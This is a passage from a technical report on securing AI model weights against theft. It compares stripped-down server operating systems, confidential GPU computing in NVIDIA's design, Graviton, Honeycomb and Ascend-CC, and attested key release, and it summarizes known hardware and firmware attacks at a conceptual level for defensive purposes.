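Many of the remaining flaws would be logic errors, which a state may prefer anyway because they rarely trigger memory tagging or cause a crash. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to move to other methods as memory errors become rarer.

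Some memory errors would also remain in unsafe code and firmware. If 4 per cent of a million-line Rust driver were unsafe, and that code had the illustrative C density of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, those 40,000 lines would contain 0.4 usable flaws on average. Google's experience suggests the real figure would be lower. The closed firmware that the driver loads would still have all its flaws.

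No language can prevent wrong permissions, like those in the Pixel 10 video driver described earlier. Rust's rules govern how a driver uses its own memory, but the programmer decides which memory the driver shares with other programs. If a Rust GPU driver let one customer's program map another's GPU memory, the code would still compile, and the program could read the other customer's model weights without causing a memory error.

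## How far can a GPU server's operating system be stripped down?

A company can shrink a server's trusted code without waiting for a Rust driver by leaving out what the server never needs, such as login services, package managers, scripting languages and drivers for absent hardware. An operating system consists of a kernel and the programs and libraries around it, called user space. User space is easy to cut, but the kernel on a server with NVIDIA GPUs is much harder to reduce.

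### Immutable images

Administrators log in to ordinary Linux servers, install packages and edit settings until nobody can say exactly what each machine runs. An immutable image instead puts the whole system in a single file, which the maker builds and signs once and every server uses read-only.

The server also has to detect changes to the file on disk. Bottlerocket, AWS's operating system for running containers, does this with a Linux feature called dm-verity. The builder divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and computes a 32-byte hash of each, which changes if the block does. The builder then hashes the hashes in groups, repeating until a single root hash remains. A one-gigabyte image has about 262,000 blocks, and 128 hashes fit into one block, so there are three layers of hashes above the data. The kernel can check any block against the root with four hash computations. It does so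 whenever it reads a block from the disk, and Bottlerocket restarts the machine if a hash is wrong. The root hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write, such as a signed boot file.

The operator updates the server by downloading a complete new image and restarting into it, so the server needs no package manager. Many of these images also omit the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

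| Attack step | Effect of a signed, read-only image without a shell |
|---|---|
| Replacing a system program or library | Blocked |
| Installing a backdoor that survives a restart | Blocked on the system disk, but not in firmware or writable data areas |
| Loading a malicious kernel module | Blocked if the kernel also accepts only signed modules |
| Using tools already on the server, or adding new ones | Harder, though an attacker can still run code in memory |
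| Exploiting a flaw in the running kernel or driver | None |
| Reading weights from a program already under the attacker's control | None |

The last two rows matter most for model weights, because dm-verity checks data read from disk, not what happens in memory. Bottlerocket's *Security Features* ranks hardening against persistent threats first among the system's goals. That suits most companies, whose intruders often stay for months, but a weight thief might need only a few minutes, since two terabytes cross a 100-gigabit network link in 160 seconds.

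Blocking persistence helps much more if the attacker has to work slowly. On the partitioned host described earlier, an attacker who could extract the weights only through a server's answers would need 1,157 days. If the server restarts every day from a clean image, the attacker has to break in 1,157 times. With an exploit that works 99 per cent of the time, the chance that every break-in succeeds is about 1 in 110,000. Using many servers at once shortens the theft but doesn't change the number of break-ins. These estimates assume that staff investigate the first failure and that the attacker has no foothold elsewhere, for example in the management controller's firmware.

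### Three minimal images

Talos Linux, from Sidero Labs, runs only Kubernetes. Kata Containers, an open-source project, puts each group of containers in its own small virtual machine and builds a guest image for confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs.

| | Bottlerocket | Talos Linux | Kata Containers' NVIDIA image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Over 250 | 40 in version 1.13 | A short list of components, including a set of basic utilities |
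| Remote administration | No login in the image, but add-on containers can provide a shell | One authenticated interface, no shell | An agent that starts and stops containers |
| Kernel modules | Lockdown mode keeps out unsigned modules | Added through system extensions | Only those signed in the same build, with loading switched off once the GPU is ready |
| NVIDIA driver | Included in separate versions of the image | A system extension | Compiled and signed during the build |
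| Updates | Signed whole image | Whole image rewritten to disk | New image with each monthly release |

The Bottlerocket count comes from InfoQ (2025). Sidero Labs' *There are less than 50 binaries in Talos Linux* gives the Talos count, up from 12 in version 1.7, and compares it with 1,280 programs in Ubuntu 26.04. The Ubuntu figure is probably too high, because the command that produced it counts the programs in a directory twice if two search paths lead there. Even half that figure would be 16 times the Talos count.

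"No shell" also means something different in each system. Bottlerocket's image has none, but AWS enables a control container by default, where staff can open shell sessions. From there they can enable an admin container and get a full root shell on the host, as can anyone who steals the right AWS credentials. Talos Linux has no emergency access, so an operator who loses the credentials has to rebuild the machine. Kata Containers' component list includes BusyBox, a bundle of basic Unix commands that often contains a shell. NVIDIA's design document for the image, *Micro VM Guest Execution Environment for Confidential Containers*, specifies no shells, so whether the image has one depends on how its builders configure BusyBox.

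Removing the shell from the operating system may hardly matter for a serving engine. The engine's container brings its own files, and an ordinary PyTorch container includes Python, which an attacker who controls the engine can use to do almost everything a shell allows. Kata's image accepts any Linux container unchanged, which is convenient for customers but does not shrink the gigabytes of machine learning libraries inside.

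The build for Kata's image starts with a full Ubuntu system, compiles NVIDIA's kernel modules and signs them with a new random key. It then deletes the private key so that nobody can later sign another module for that kernel. A second stage copies only the necessary files into an empty file system. When the virtual machine starts, a small Rust program called NVRC loads the modules and blocks further module loading until the next restart. The host never loads the driver, because NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* requires operators to pass the GPU directly to the virtual machine.

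Much of the rest is still only planned. The design document marks the stripped file system and signed modules as done, but lists SELinux rules, block-by-block measurement of the root file system and a monitor for kernel tampering as numbered tasks. It also calls NVRC formally verified, but gives no theorem showing what the proof covers.

Other designers of confidential GPU systems also start from Ubuntu. Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models, uses a minimal Ubuntu image because GPU workloads need broad driver and package support. Its builds are reproducible, so an outsider can rebuild the image from source and get the same bytes. Tinfoil also protects the weight files with dm-verity, which detects changes to the weights but doesn't keep them secret. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a guest based on Ubuntu 24.04 with a minimal set of packages.

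### The kernel under the image

All of these images contain a Linux kernel, which is much larger than the remaining user space. Builders can leave out kernel features when they compile it. *Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect for guests in confidential virtual machines, where the host may be hostile. It compares three Linux kernels with its own, using an automatic tool to count the places where each kernel reads data that the host could have manipulated. The last column applies the illustrative flaw density used earlier.

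| Kernel | Features enabled | Lines compiled in | Inputs from the host | Expected usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, Linux 5.19 | 2,877 | 2,048,000 | 15,628 | 20 |
| Linux 5.19 adapted for Intel's confidential machines | 2,836 | 2,046,000 | 1,098 | 20 |
| Linux 6.1 configured for Amazon's Firecracker | 789 | 1,067,000 | 911 | 11 |
| Gramine-TDX | Not applicable | 57,000 | 177 | 0.6 |

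The first two rows show that the attack surface can shrink greatly while the trusted code base barely changes. Intel's changes removed 93 per cent of the inputs from the host but only 0.1 per cent of the code.

Even with the reduced set of inputs, an attack called Heckler could give the host control of the virtual machine. The host sent the guest an old type of interrupt that Linux mishandled. Kernel developers have since fixed the flaw, and Gramine-TDX ignores that interrupt.

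Firecracker's kernel has about half as many lines as Ubuntu's, but a GPU server also has to load NVIDIA's driver. With the 935,000 lines of the open version, the Firecracker kernel comes to about two million lines, which is roughly where Ubuntu's started. Ubuntu's would grow to three million. The reduction is therefore a third instead of a half, and at the illustrative density 20 usable flaws remain. (The two counts use different methods, so the sum is only approximate.)

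Gramine-TDX is so much smaller because it runs a single process and relies on the host for the file system and network connections. It encrypts files before passing them to the host, but the application has to encrypt its own network traffic. Programs that mostly compute ran on average 1 to 25 per cent slower, while programs with heavy file or network traffic could fall to 6 per cent of their normal performance. Gramine-TDX can't use a GPU, and NVIDIA's driver won't run on it. A kernel like this, with a 57 per cent chance of having no usable flaw, might still suit the guard or the decryption code.

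### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The fullest deployed example of a stripped-down AI server is Apple's system for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers' operating system as a hardened subset of the foundations of iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote shells, interactive debugging, general-purpose logging and the monitoring tools that data centers normally depend on. Only log entries and measurements whose format Apple has defined and audited in advance can leave a server, and staff can't log in, even during an outage.

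Apple also replaced the machine learning stack with its own inference software. The control and dispatch layers are written in Swift, a memory-safe language, and the first steps of processing a request run in separate address spaces. Each server runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed for that server, and those programs can't generate new machine code while running. Ordinary machine learning software would struggle under these rules because its compilers produce new programs on the server.

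Apple records a fingerprint of every Private Cloud Compute software release in a public log in which any edit can be detected, and promises to publish the software within 90 days. A user's device sends requests only to servers that prove, through attestation, that they are running a logged release. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduces tools that let researchers inspect each release and start it in a virtual machine on a Mac. According to SecurityWeek, Apple also published source code for several components and offers $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

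No serious break of the system has become widely known since then. This is moderately good evidence that it resists ordinary attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists states, which would keep such an exploit secret. The virtual machine also differs from the real servers, since Apple had to adapt the boot process and kernel, and it uses virtual graphics instead of the GPU. Related kernels have had flaws too. Calif built a macOS kernel exploit this year that started from an ordinary account. Private Cloud Compute doesn't offer such accounts, but an attacker who took over the inference software might reach a similar position.

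Private Cloud Compute avoids third-party drivers because it runs on Apple's own chips. Apple designs the processor and the GPU and writes the driver, so it can remove or rewrite any layer and publish the result. The driver is still part of the trusted code, but one company is responsible for all of it. A company that uses NVIDIA GPUs can also remove the shell and restrict logs, but it can't rewrite NVIDIA's firmware.

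Apple designed the system to protect users' data, and some of its protections don't work for model weights. Only a small group of servers can read each request, and Apple hides who sent it, so an attacker who takes over one server sees a small, random part of the traffic. But a server that runs a whole model holds all of its weights, so an attacker could steal them by taking over that server alone. Publishing the software lets outside researchers find flaws, but it also gives a state an exact copy of the target on which to perfect an exploit. An AI company could instead show its software images to selected auditors and publish only their fingerprints.

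### Unikernels and forwarded GPU calls

A unikernel goes further than a reduced kernel. It links one application with only the system code it uses, and the result boots directly as a virtual machine. Kuenzer (2021) presents Unikraft, which breaks the operating system into small libraries so that developers can choose the ones they need. No barrier separates the application from its kernel, and a system call is a function call. A flaw in the application therefore exposes the whole virtual machine, and only the hypervisor contains the damage. This adds little risk on a machine that runs only a serving engine, because anyone who controls the engine can get the weights anyway.

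The GPU driver doesn't fit into a unikernel. CUDA is closed software built for a full operating system, and the Hermit project, which develops a unikernel in Rust, considers direct support for NVIDIA GPUs infeasible. Researchers therefore put a small library in the unikernel that sends each CUDA call and its data to a process on a machine with a GPU and a normal driver. That process makes the call and sends back the result. *Multi-Tenant Virtual GPUs for Optimising Performance of a Financial Risk Application* (2016) used an earlier system of this kind, rCUDA, to share GPUs across a network.

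In *GPU Acceleration in Unikernels Using Cricket GPU Virtualization*, Eiling, Kröning and colleagues (2023) ran the same Rust programs in four settings. The last row shows the calculated time for two terabytes of weights at the measured speed.

| | Linux without a virtual machine | Linux virtual machine | Unikraft | Hermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a GPU program, microseconds | 26 | 81 | 69 | 53 |
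| Copying data to the GPU, GB per second | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Matrix multiplication sample, seconds | 3.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Linear solver sample, seconds | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Loading two terabytes of weights | 11 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.1 hours | 70 minutes |

The unikernels launched GPU programs faster than the Linux virtual machine but moved data five to nine times more slowly, which Eiling and colleagues attribute to the unikernels' networking. The GPU calls measured without a virtual machine were probably forwarded too, since merely counting the GPUs took 24 microseconds. A program that called its GPU directly would therefore probably be faster still.

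Slow copying is tolerable when serving a model, because the GPU machine could load the weights itself and the engine exchanges little data with it after that. The delay on each call may matter more. If an engine launched 1,000 GPU programs per token and waited for every reply, the launches alone would take 53 milliseconds on Hermit, which would limit each conversation to about 19 tokens a second. The engine could avoid much of this delay by sending many launches in one message.

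Forwarding moves the driver to another machine but doesn't remove it from the trusted code. The GPU machine still runs Linux, NVIDIA's kernel driver, CUDA and the GPU firmware, and it holds the plaintext weights. The engine in the unikernel also remains trusted, and forwarding adds its own software, so the total amount of trusted code grows.

The company gains a GPU machine without Python, Kubernetes or an internet connection. An attacker who has taken over the engine can reach the driver only through the forwarded calls. How much this helps depends on the interface. CUDA has hundreds of functions, and forwarding all of them leaves the driver widely exposed. vAccel offers whole operations instead of individual GPU calls, and Nanos and Mainas demonstrated it with image classification in *Hardware accelerated applications on Unikernels for Serverless Computing*. A language model server could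 work the same way, with a single operation that takes tokens and returns tokens. An attacker would then have a much smaller interface to attack, but the serving engine would have to move to the GPU machine alongside the driver.

### Debugging, monitoring and patching

A sealed image is workable for a fixed serving system because its software rarely changes. On a research cluster, people run new code every day and need debuggers, performance profilers and detailed logs to find out why it failed. Under Apple's rule that only predefined measurements may leave a server, they would have to request a new image to answer many small questions.

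Monitoring for intruders also conflicts with isolation. NVIDIA's design document describes DOCA AppShield, a tool that runs on a separate processor on the network card and reads a virtual machine's memory from outside, where an intruder can't disable it. Confidential computing blocks that access. NVIDIA is working on an optional mode that would let the tool read selected memory, but the card's firmware would then become trusted code, and that memory could contain weights or keys.

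Patching gets simpler in one way, because staff can check and carry a single signed file into an isolated cluster instead of hundreds of packages. However, Linux can repair certain kernel flaws without a restart by loading a module with the corrected code, and a server that has switched off module loading can't do this. Staff have to build, test and sign a new image and restart every machine. Restarting for half an hour a week takes up only 0.3 per cent of a training run's time. Waiting for the next release is a bigger problem, because with monthly images a flaw published on a random day stays open for about 15 days on average. A company that relies on such images therefore has to be able to make an emergency build within hours.

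Building small images is also slow. In *Beyond Yocto*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, engineers describe wanting to replace Yocto, a toolkit for assembling small Linux systems from source. They considered moving their applications into containers on a minimal base to make changes easier, but worried that this would enlarge the trusted code.

The practical answer is to keep two operating system images, one with shells and debuggers for experiments on small models or random weights, and a sealed one for anything that touches the most valuable weights. Some faults appear only at full scale, so staff will sometimes have to add an approved measurement to the sealed image and wait for the next build. The two images also have to stay distinct. When zkSecurity audited dstack, a minimal system for confidential virtual machines, it found that the production image still contained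 a management agent that let the supposedly untrusted host send commands to the guest.

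## Can the GPU driver be taken out of the trusted code?

A server with NVIDIA GPUs has to run NVIDIA's driver, no matter how much a company strips down its operating system. Researchers have built systems that keep data on a GPU secret even if an attacker controls the driver. NVIDIA sells a different kind of protection, in which the driver is still part of the trusted code but the host can't access it or the weights.

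### What the driver controls

The driver manages the GPU's memory. A GPU program uses virtual addresses, which page tables in GPU memory translate into physical locations. The driver picks the location of every object and writes the page tables over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the CPU (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, *Graviton*, 2018). GPUs rely on these tables to keep different programs' data apart, so a compromised driver can map a page of weights into the attacker's program.

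The driver also delivers the commands that start GPU programs. CUDA turns each call from PyTorch into a group of commands, which include the address of the program's code and its inputs. An attacker who controls the driver can substitute a program that copies the weights somewhere the attacker can read.

The driver's third job is moving data between host memory and GPU memory. Copy engines on the GPU transfer the data by DMA, and the driver can start a copy in either direction. On an unprotected GPU, the host can also read GPU memory directly through a window in the processor's address space.

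### NVIDIA's protected virtual machine

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued it in Blackwell. It requires Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, processor features that encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key the host can't read. The protected virtual machine has exclusive use of the GPU and runs NVIDIA's driver. Because NVIDIA publishes few details, Gu and colleagues reconstructed the design by adding measurement code to the open driver and intercepting calls from the closed CUDA libraries.

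When the machine starts, the driver sends the GPU its signed firmware. The driver and the firmware then agree on a shared secret and, on an H100, derive 44 keys from it. Thirty-two of the keys protect the GPU's eight copy engines, with separate keys for each direction and for the kernel driver and CUDA. The GSP, which manages the GPU, and SEC2, a security processor on the same chip, have six keys each.

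The GPU also blocks most of the host's access to its control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the 16 MB window through which a host normally reaches these registers. With protection switched on, the number that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of the remaining registers do.

Attestation then shows the virtual machine that it is connected to a genuine GPU with approved firmware. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret into each chip during manufacturing. The GPU derives an attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses the key to sign a report containing hashes of its firmware and configuration. A checking program in the virtual machine verifies a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, queries an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates, and compares the hashes with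 reference values from NVIDIA. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver can't supply a false one.

Software in the virtual machine can now encrypt the weights and put them in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them into a protected region of GPU memory. Once a GPU's compute engine has used this region, the hardware stops the engine from accessing memory outside it. Gu and colleagues had to infer some of CUDA's role because its code is closed.

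The trusted code for the weights therefore no longer includes the host's kernel, its hypervisor or the server's orchestration agent. The driver stays because it negotiates the secret from which all 44 keys are derived and gives CUDA the keys it needs. An attacker who controls the driver can decrypt everything the GPU sends back. The guest kernel, CUDA and the serving engine also stay trusted, so confidential computing mostly reduces the number of places from which an attacker can reach this code.

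### What a hostile host can still see

Gu and colleagues examined six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

| Path | Purpose | What a hostile host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Managing the GPU | Read unencrypted bookkeeping fields, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Driver transfers through the GSP | Reading and writing small pieces of GPU memory | Estimate the size of a transfer from its timing |
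| Fault reports | Telling the driver about memory errors | See when a new report arrives |
| Shared CPU–GPU memory | Moving pages between the two | See and alter queue pointers in the set-up channel, although signatures should still block altered commands |
| Memory erasure | Clearing memory that programs have released | Read the erase commands and alter the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Moving weights and starting GPU programs | Unknown |

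None of the findings exposed the weights. The altered completion signals may be the most worrying, since they could make the driver treat memory as erased when it still holds data. The researchers did not demonstrate a theft this way. The last row matters most for a company guarding weights, because the path that carries the weights is the one outsiders can't inspect.

Large models also need many GPUs, and the tests used only one. A later NVIDIA mode, Protected PCIe, lets one virtual machine use several H100s but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted for speed. An attacker who can tap the links or switches between the GPUs could read that traffic. Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to encrypt it.

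NVIDIA also plans to let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, which would remove the staging buffers. Version 590 of its driver still used the buffers on both generations. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for encrypting the PCIe link and authenticating devices. Direct access would remove a complicated part of the driver, but the driver would still be trusted.

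### What NVIDIA's protection costs

The slowdown depends mainly on how much data crosses the boundary. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, served three models of seven to eight billion parameters on one H100 and swapped them in and out of GPU memory as requests arrived. Protection cut throughput by 31 to 41 per cent and made requests take 25 to 43 per cent longer. With a 40-second deadline, the protected server answered 50 per cent of requests in time and the unprotected one answered 70 per cent. With an 80-second deadline, both answered more than 90 per cent.

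Most of the delay came from encrypting and decrypting the models as they loaded. If a company loads one model and leaves it in place, this delay happens only once, so its overhead should be much lower.

Training has to move far more data between GPUs. In a common method, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the GPUs add up their gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) by passing chunks of them around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each splits its gradients into *n* chunks, and the exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds. In every round, each GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another. For gradients of total size *G*, each GPU therefore encrypts 2*G*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.5*G* with four GPUs and always less than 2*G*. Adding GPUs increases the number of rounds and shrinks the chunks, so each GPU encrypts more messages of smaller size.

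Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training steps on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Grouping gradients into larger messages reduced the slowdown to 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four. These results assume encrypted links between GPUs, so they don't apply to H100s in Protected PCIe mode. They show how much closing that gap with this method would slow training, and why NVIDIA left the links unencrypted. Neither study measured a Blackwell cluster, where encryption built into the links could slow training much less.

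### Graviton and a GPU that manages its own memory

Graviton, a 2018 design from Microsoft Research unrelated to Amazon's processors of the same name, takes control of GPU memory away from the driver. The driver still decides where to put each object, but it must send requests to the GPU's command processor, which updates the page tables. The command processor records the owner of each 4 KB page in a part of GPU memory that neither the host nor GPU programs can read. This record uses about 0.2 per cent of memory, or 12 MB on a 6 GB GPU.

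| Request from the driver | Condition |
|---|---|
| Create a protected channel, a queue for an application's commands | The pages that will hold its page tables are free and in protected memory |
| Map a page into an application's address space | The page is free or already belongs to the same application |
| Unmap a protected page | The request carries a code that only the application's key can produce |
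| Destroy a protected channel | The request carries such a code, or the GPU erases the channel's data first |

If a compromised driver tries to map a page of weights into an attacker's program, the second check blocks the mapping. The command processor also returns an authenticated summary of each allocation, so the application can confirm that the driver put the weights in protected memory. A hostile driver can still shut the application down, but it cannot read the application's data.

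The application encrypts its commands with a key it shares with the command processor, and a counter in each command reveals whether the host has dropped, repeated or reordered any. The application and its version of the CUDA runtime run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects from the operating system. Both must still be trusted, as must the GPU's hardware and firmware.

Volos and colleagues measured an overhead of 17 to 33 per cent, mostly from encryption. They used NVIDIA Titan GPUs with open-source drivers and emulated the new hardware features, so a real chip could perform differently. Their design changes the command processor and the PCIe controller but not the GPU's cores or memory controller.

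NVIDIA's products share several of Graviton's features, including a protected memory region, encrypted commands and an identity fused into the chip. But NVIDIA left page tables under the driver's control and put the driver inside the protected virtual machine. This let customers keep their programs unchanged but made the trusted code base much larger.

### Honeycomb and checked GPU programs

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, remove the driver from the trusted code on an existing AMD GPU without changing the GPU's hardware. Honeycomb examines each GPU program before it runs and allows it only if the program can't reach memory outside its permitted regions. Suppose a program has 1,000 blocks of 256 threads and each thread writes four bytes at

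address = start + 4 × (thread + 256 × block).

Threads are numbered from 0 to 255 and blocks from 0 to 999, so the last byte written is 1,023,999 bytes after the start of the buffer. The program is safe if the buffer has at least 1,024,000 bytes, and Honeycomb checks such conditions each time the program starts. The matrix arithmetic that dominates language models accesses memory in similarly regular patterns. If a program writes to an address that it read from memory, the developer has to add a check that runs on the GPU.

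The checker works on the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Its designers chose simple arithmetic over a general theorem prover because Z3, a common one, would have added about 525,000 lines to the trusted code.

Two small monitors cover the driver's other jobs. One runs inside the application's protected virtual machine, with higher privilege than Linux, and lets the application start only programs that have passed the check. The other runs beneath the driver and stops it from mapping one application's private memory into another.

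Mai and colleagues report 82,738 lines of trusted code, although the components they list add up to 82,378. About 51,000 of these are the Rust runtime. Honeycomb replaces about 1.9 million lines of trusted code in the Linux kernel and AMD's GPU software. At the illustrative density, the expected number of usable flaws falls from 19 to 0.8, and the chance of having none rises from almost zero to 44 per cent. The reported total excludes AMD's processor and GPU firmware, and the application, which handles its data in plaintext.

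Running BERT, a small language model, took 2 per cent longer, and training a small GPT model took no longer. The largest slowdown was 27 per cent, for an image filter. Starting an empty GPU program took 25 microseconds instead of 13. An engine that started 1,000 programs per token and waited for each would take about 12 milliseconds longer per token. The researchers used a consumer GPU with 16 GB of memory, and the largest model had 124 million parameters. They had to patch AMD's software because changing PyTorch to load the checked programs was too difficult.

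Honeycomb restricts where a GPU program can write but not what it writes, so a program that copies model weights into the memory reserved for answers would pass its check. A better checker of this type would have the same gap. Honeycomb is better at isolating customers who share a GPU than at protecting weights. No major GPU maker is known to have adopted this kind of load-time checking.

### Ascend-CC and an untrusted host

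*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest by treating the entire host as hostile, including its processor. The prototype runs on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural network accelerator, with modified firmware and no hardware changes. PyTorch and the driver run on the host as usual but handle only encrypted weights, programs and user data.

The model's owner and the user each agree on a key with the accelerator. The host copies the encrypted model and input into the accelerator's memory and sends the command to start. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator's firmware removes the host's access to that memory. It then runs the model, encrypts the result with the user's key and gives the host access only to the memory that holds the result. It overwrites the old input with zeros before the host can send a new one.

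A hostile host could still try to insert an extra task that copies weights into the result, so the accelerator checks the whole sequence of tasks. Let MAC<sub>K</sub>(*x*) be a code that only someone with key *K* can compute for the data *x*. The owner computes *B* = MAC<sub>owner</sub>(program 1, program 2, …) over the model's programs in order. The host chooses where to load each program, so the user computes one code over the list of start addresses and another over *B*. The accelerator recomputes all three codes from what is in its memory and stops if any differs. Like the recorded GPU programs that a minimal serving stack could use, a fixed sequence suits a server that runs one frozen model. Researchers who change their programs every day would need new codes each time.

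Protection slowed a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91 per cent and an eight-billion-parameter model by 0.028 per cent. The larger model slows less because decrypting a prompt takes a fraction of a millisecond regardless of how long the model runs. These figures exclude the time needed to decrypt the model, which happens once.

The design still has practical limits. At each step, a language model outputs a score for every possible next token, and the accelerator encrypts these scores for the user. Whoever holds the user's key has to choose the token and send it back, which takes a network round trip per token unless a trusted machine nearby makes the choice. An Ascend 910A also has only 32 GB of memory, so two terabytes of weights would need at least 63 accelerators, and the traffic between them would need protection too.

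Ascend-CC removes the host's Linux and driver from the trusted code, but relies on another Linux kernel inside the accelerator. The accelerator's control processor boots this small kernel, which manages the hardware and the link to the host.

| Design | Is the host's GPU driver trusted? | Main trusted code that remains | Hardware changes | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Yes, inside the protected virtual machine | Guest Linux, driver, CUDA, serving engine, GPU firmware, processor isolation | Built into the product | Throughput 31–41% lower when swapping models |
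| Graviton | No | Application and runtime in an enclave, GPU firmware, processor isolation | Command processor and PCIe controller | 17–33%, partly emulated |
| Honeycomb | No | Application, checker, two monitors, GPU firmware, processor isolation | None to the GPU, but needs a protected connection to it | 0–2% for language models, up to 27% for others |
| Ascend-CC | No | Accelerator firmware, including a small Linux kernel | None | 0.03–0.9% per pass |

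Only NVIDIA's design is a product that a company can buy for large NVIDIA clusters.

### Which attacks help a remote intruder

An intruder who gets in through requests sent to the model doesn't need to defeat confidential computing, because the serving engine already runs inside the protected virtual machine.

With confidential computing, an intruder who has taken over the host, for example through a flaw in the container toolkit, also needs a flaw in the processor's isolation. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies that found such flaws, eight in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX. The methods include malicious interrupts, faults caused by software, and leaks through the processor's performance counters and caches. Most require only control of the host's software, so a remote attacker could use them. Processor makers have to fix these flaws with firmware and microcode updates, which a company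 may be slow to install on an isolated cluster. A state with one such unpatched flaw could use it against every server with the same processor.

A leak too slow to carry the weights could still expose a session key. A host that had recorded the encrypted weights as they passed through the staging buffer could then decrypt them. Graviton, Honeycomb and Ascend-CC all exclude side channels from their security claims. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) criticized earlier GPU designs for this omission and demonstrated an attack.

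Attacks on the memory bus need physical access. Three published in October 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, use a cheap device placed between a processor and its memory modules. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and affects both Intel's and AMD's protection. GPU memory is harder to tap because it sits in the same package as the GPU, but the weights pass through the virtual machine's main memory first.

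A remote intruder can't insert a device into the company's servers, but could still use the attack in TEE.fail. TEE.fail extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports, and showed that someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, including in NVIDIA's GPU design. A state could buy its own server, extract the key and present that server to the company's system as a genuine place to send weights. The company can prevent this by releasing decryption keys only to the individual processors and GPUs in its inventory, rather than to any machine with a valid report. Against a state that can bribe technicians or tamper with deliveries, the company also needs to lock and monitor its hardware, as the SL5 draft calls for around accelerators.

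### Trusting the firmware and its signing keys

All four designs trust the accelerator's firmware, and those that exclude the driver rely on the firmware even more. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, and even its basic structure is hard to determine from outside. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA attributes attestation to one security processor in a talk and to another in its patents. They conclude that the discrepancy doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it means outsiders can't confirm what some parts inside that boundary do.

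*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs in which an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel replaces the GPU's firmware. The driver on these systems loads firmware without checking a signature. The altered firmware can change a model's results and read protected memory at more than 40 MB a second. At that speed, reading two terabytes of weights would take about 14 hours. Hasan describes the attack second-hand and tested his own defence only in an emulation.

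MOLE would not work directly on an H100, which runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. An attacker would need NVIDIA's signing key, a flaw in the signature check, or a flaw in the signed firmware. The signature checks, some of them written in SPARK, are probably among the better-protected parts. The firmware that runs after them is more exposed, because the driver constantly sends it commands and an attacker who has taken over the virtual machine can send it commands too.

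NVIDIA's keys are another single point of failure. NVIDIA signs the firmware, vouches for each GPU's identity and publishes the reference values that the checking program uses. Anyone who gained control of all three, by theft, bribery or legal compulsion, could produce malicious firmware that passes every check, including attestation.

Old firmware is a more ordinary risk. The checking program reads the firmware version from the GPU's report and fetches the reference values for that version, so outdated firmware with a known flaw can still match. The company therefore has to set a minimum version itself. An isolated cluster also can't query NVIDIA's online services, so its staff have to import copies of the reference values and the list of revoked certificates. Until they do, the cluster may keep accepting a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked.

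## Can orchestration code be kept from the plaintext weights?

Confidential computing takes the host's software out of the trusted code for the weights, but a company still needs that software to run its cluster. A scheduler picks a server for each job, a container runtime starts the job, and monitoring tools report on it. Models also call agent tools to run code or fetch data. Many of these programs have administrator rights on thousands of servers, and engineers change them often, so an attacker with a stock of zero-days would probably start with them. The aim is to keep the plaintext weights from an attacker who controls all of these programs, even though that attacker could stop jobs and copy encrypted files.

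### From encrypted job to decrypted weights

The usual method is attested key release, in which a key service gives the decryption key only to a machine that has proved what code it loaded. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, contains a reference design.

Before any job runs, the company builds the software image for its protected virtual machines and records the image's hashes. It encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the key service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can then sit on ordinary storage.

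When the scheduler picks a server, the host starts the protected virtual machine and passes it the encrypted weights. Code inside the virtual machine creates a new public and private key pair. The processor signs a report containing the hashes of the loaded software and the new public key. The virtual machine sends this report and the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the signature, compares the hashes with its approved list, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the public key from the report and sends it back. The virtual machine recovers the data key with its private key, uses it to decrypt the weights and loads them onto the GPU.

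All these messages pass through the untrusted host. If the host copies a genuine report and submits it as its own, the service still encrypts the reply for the machine that made the report. If the host replaces the public key in the report with its own, the signature no longer matches.

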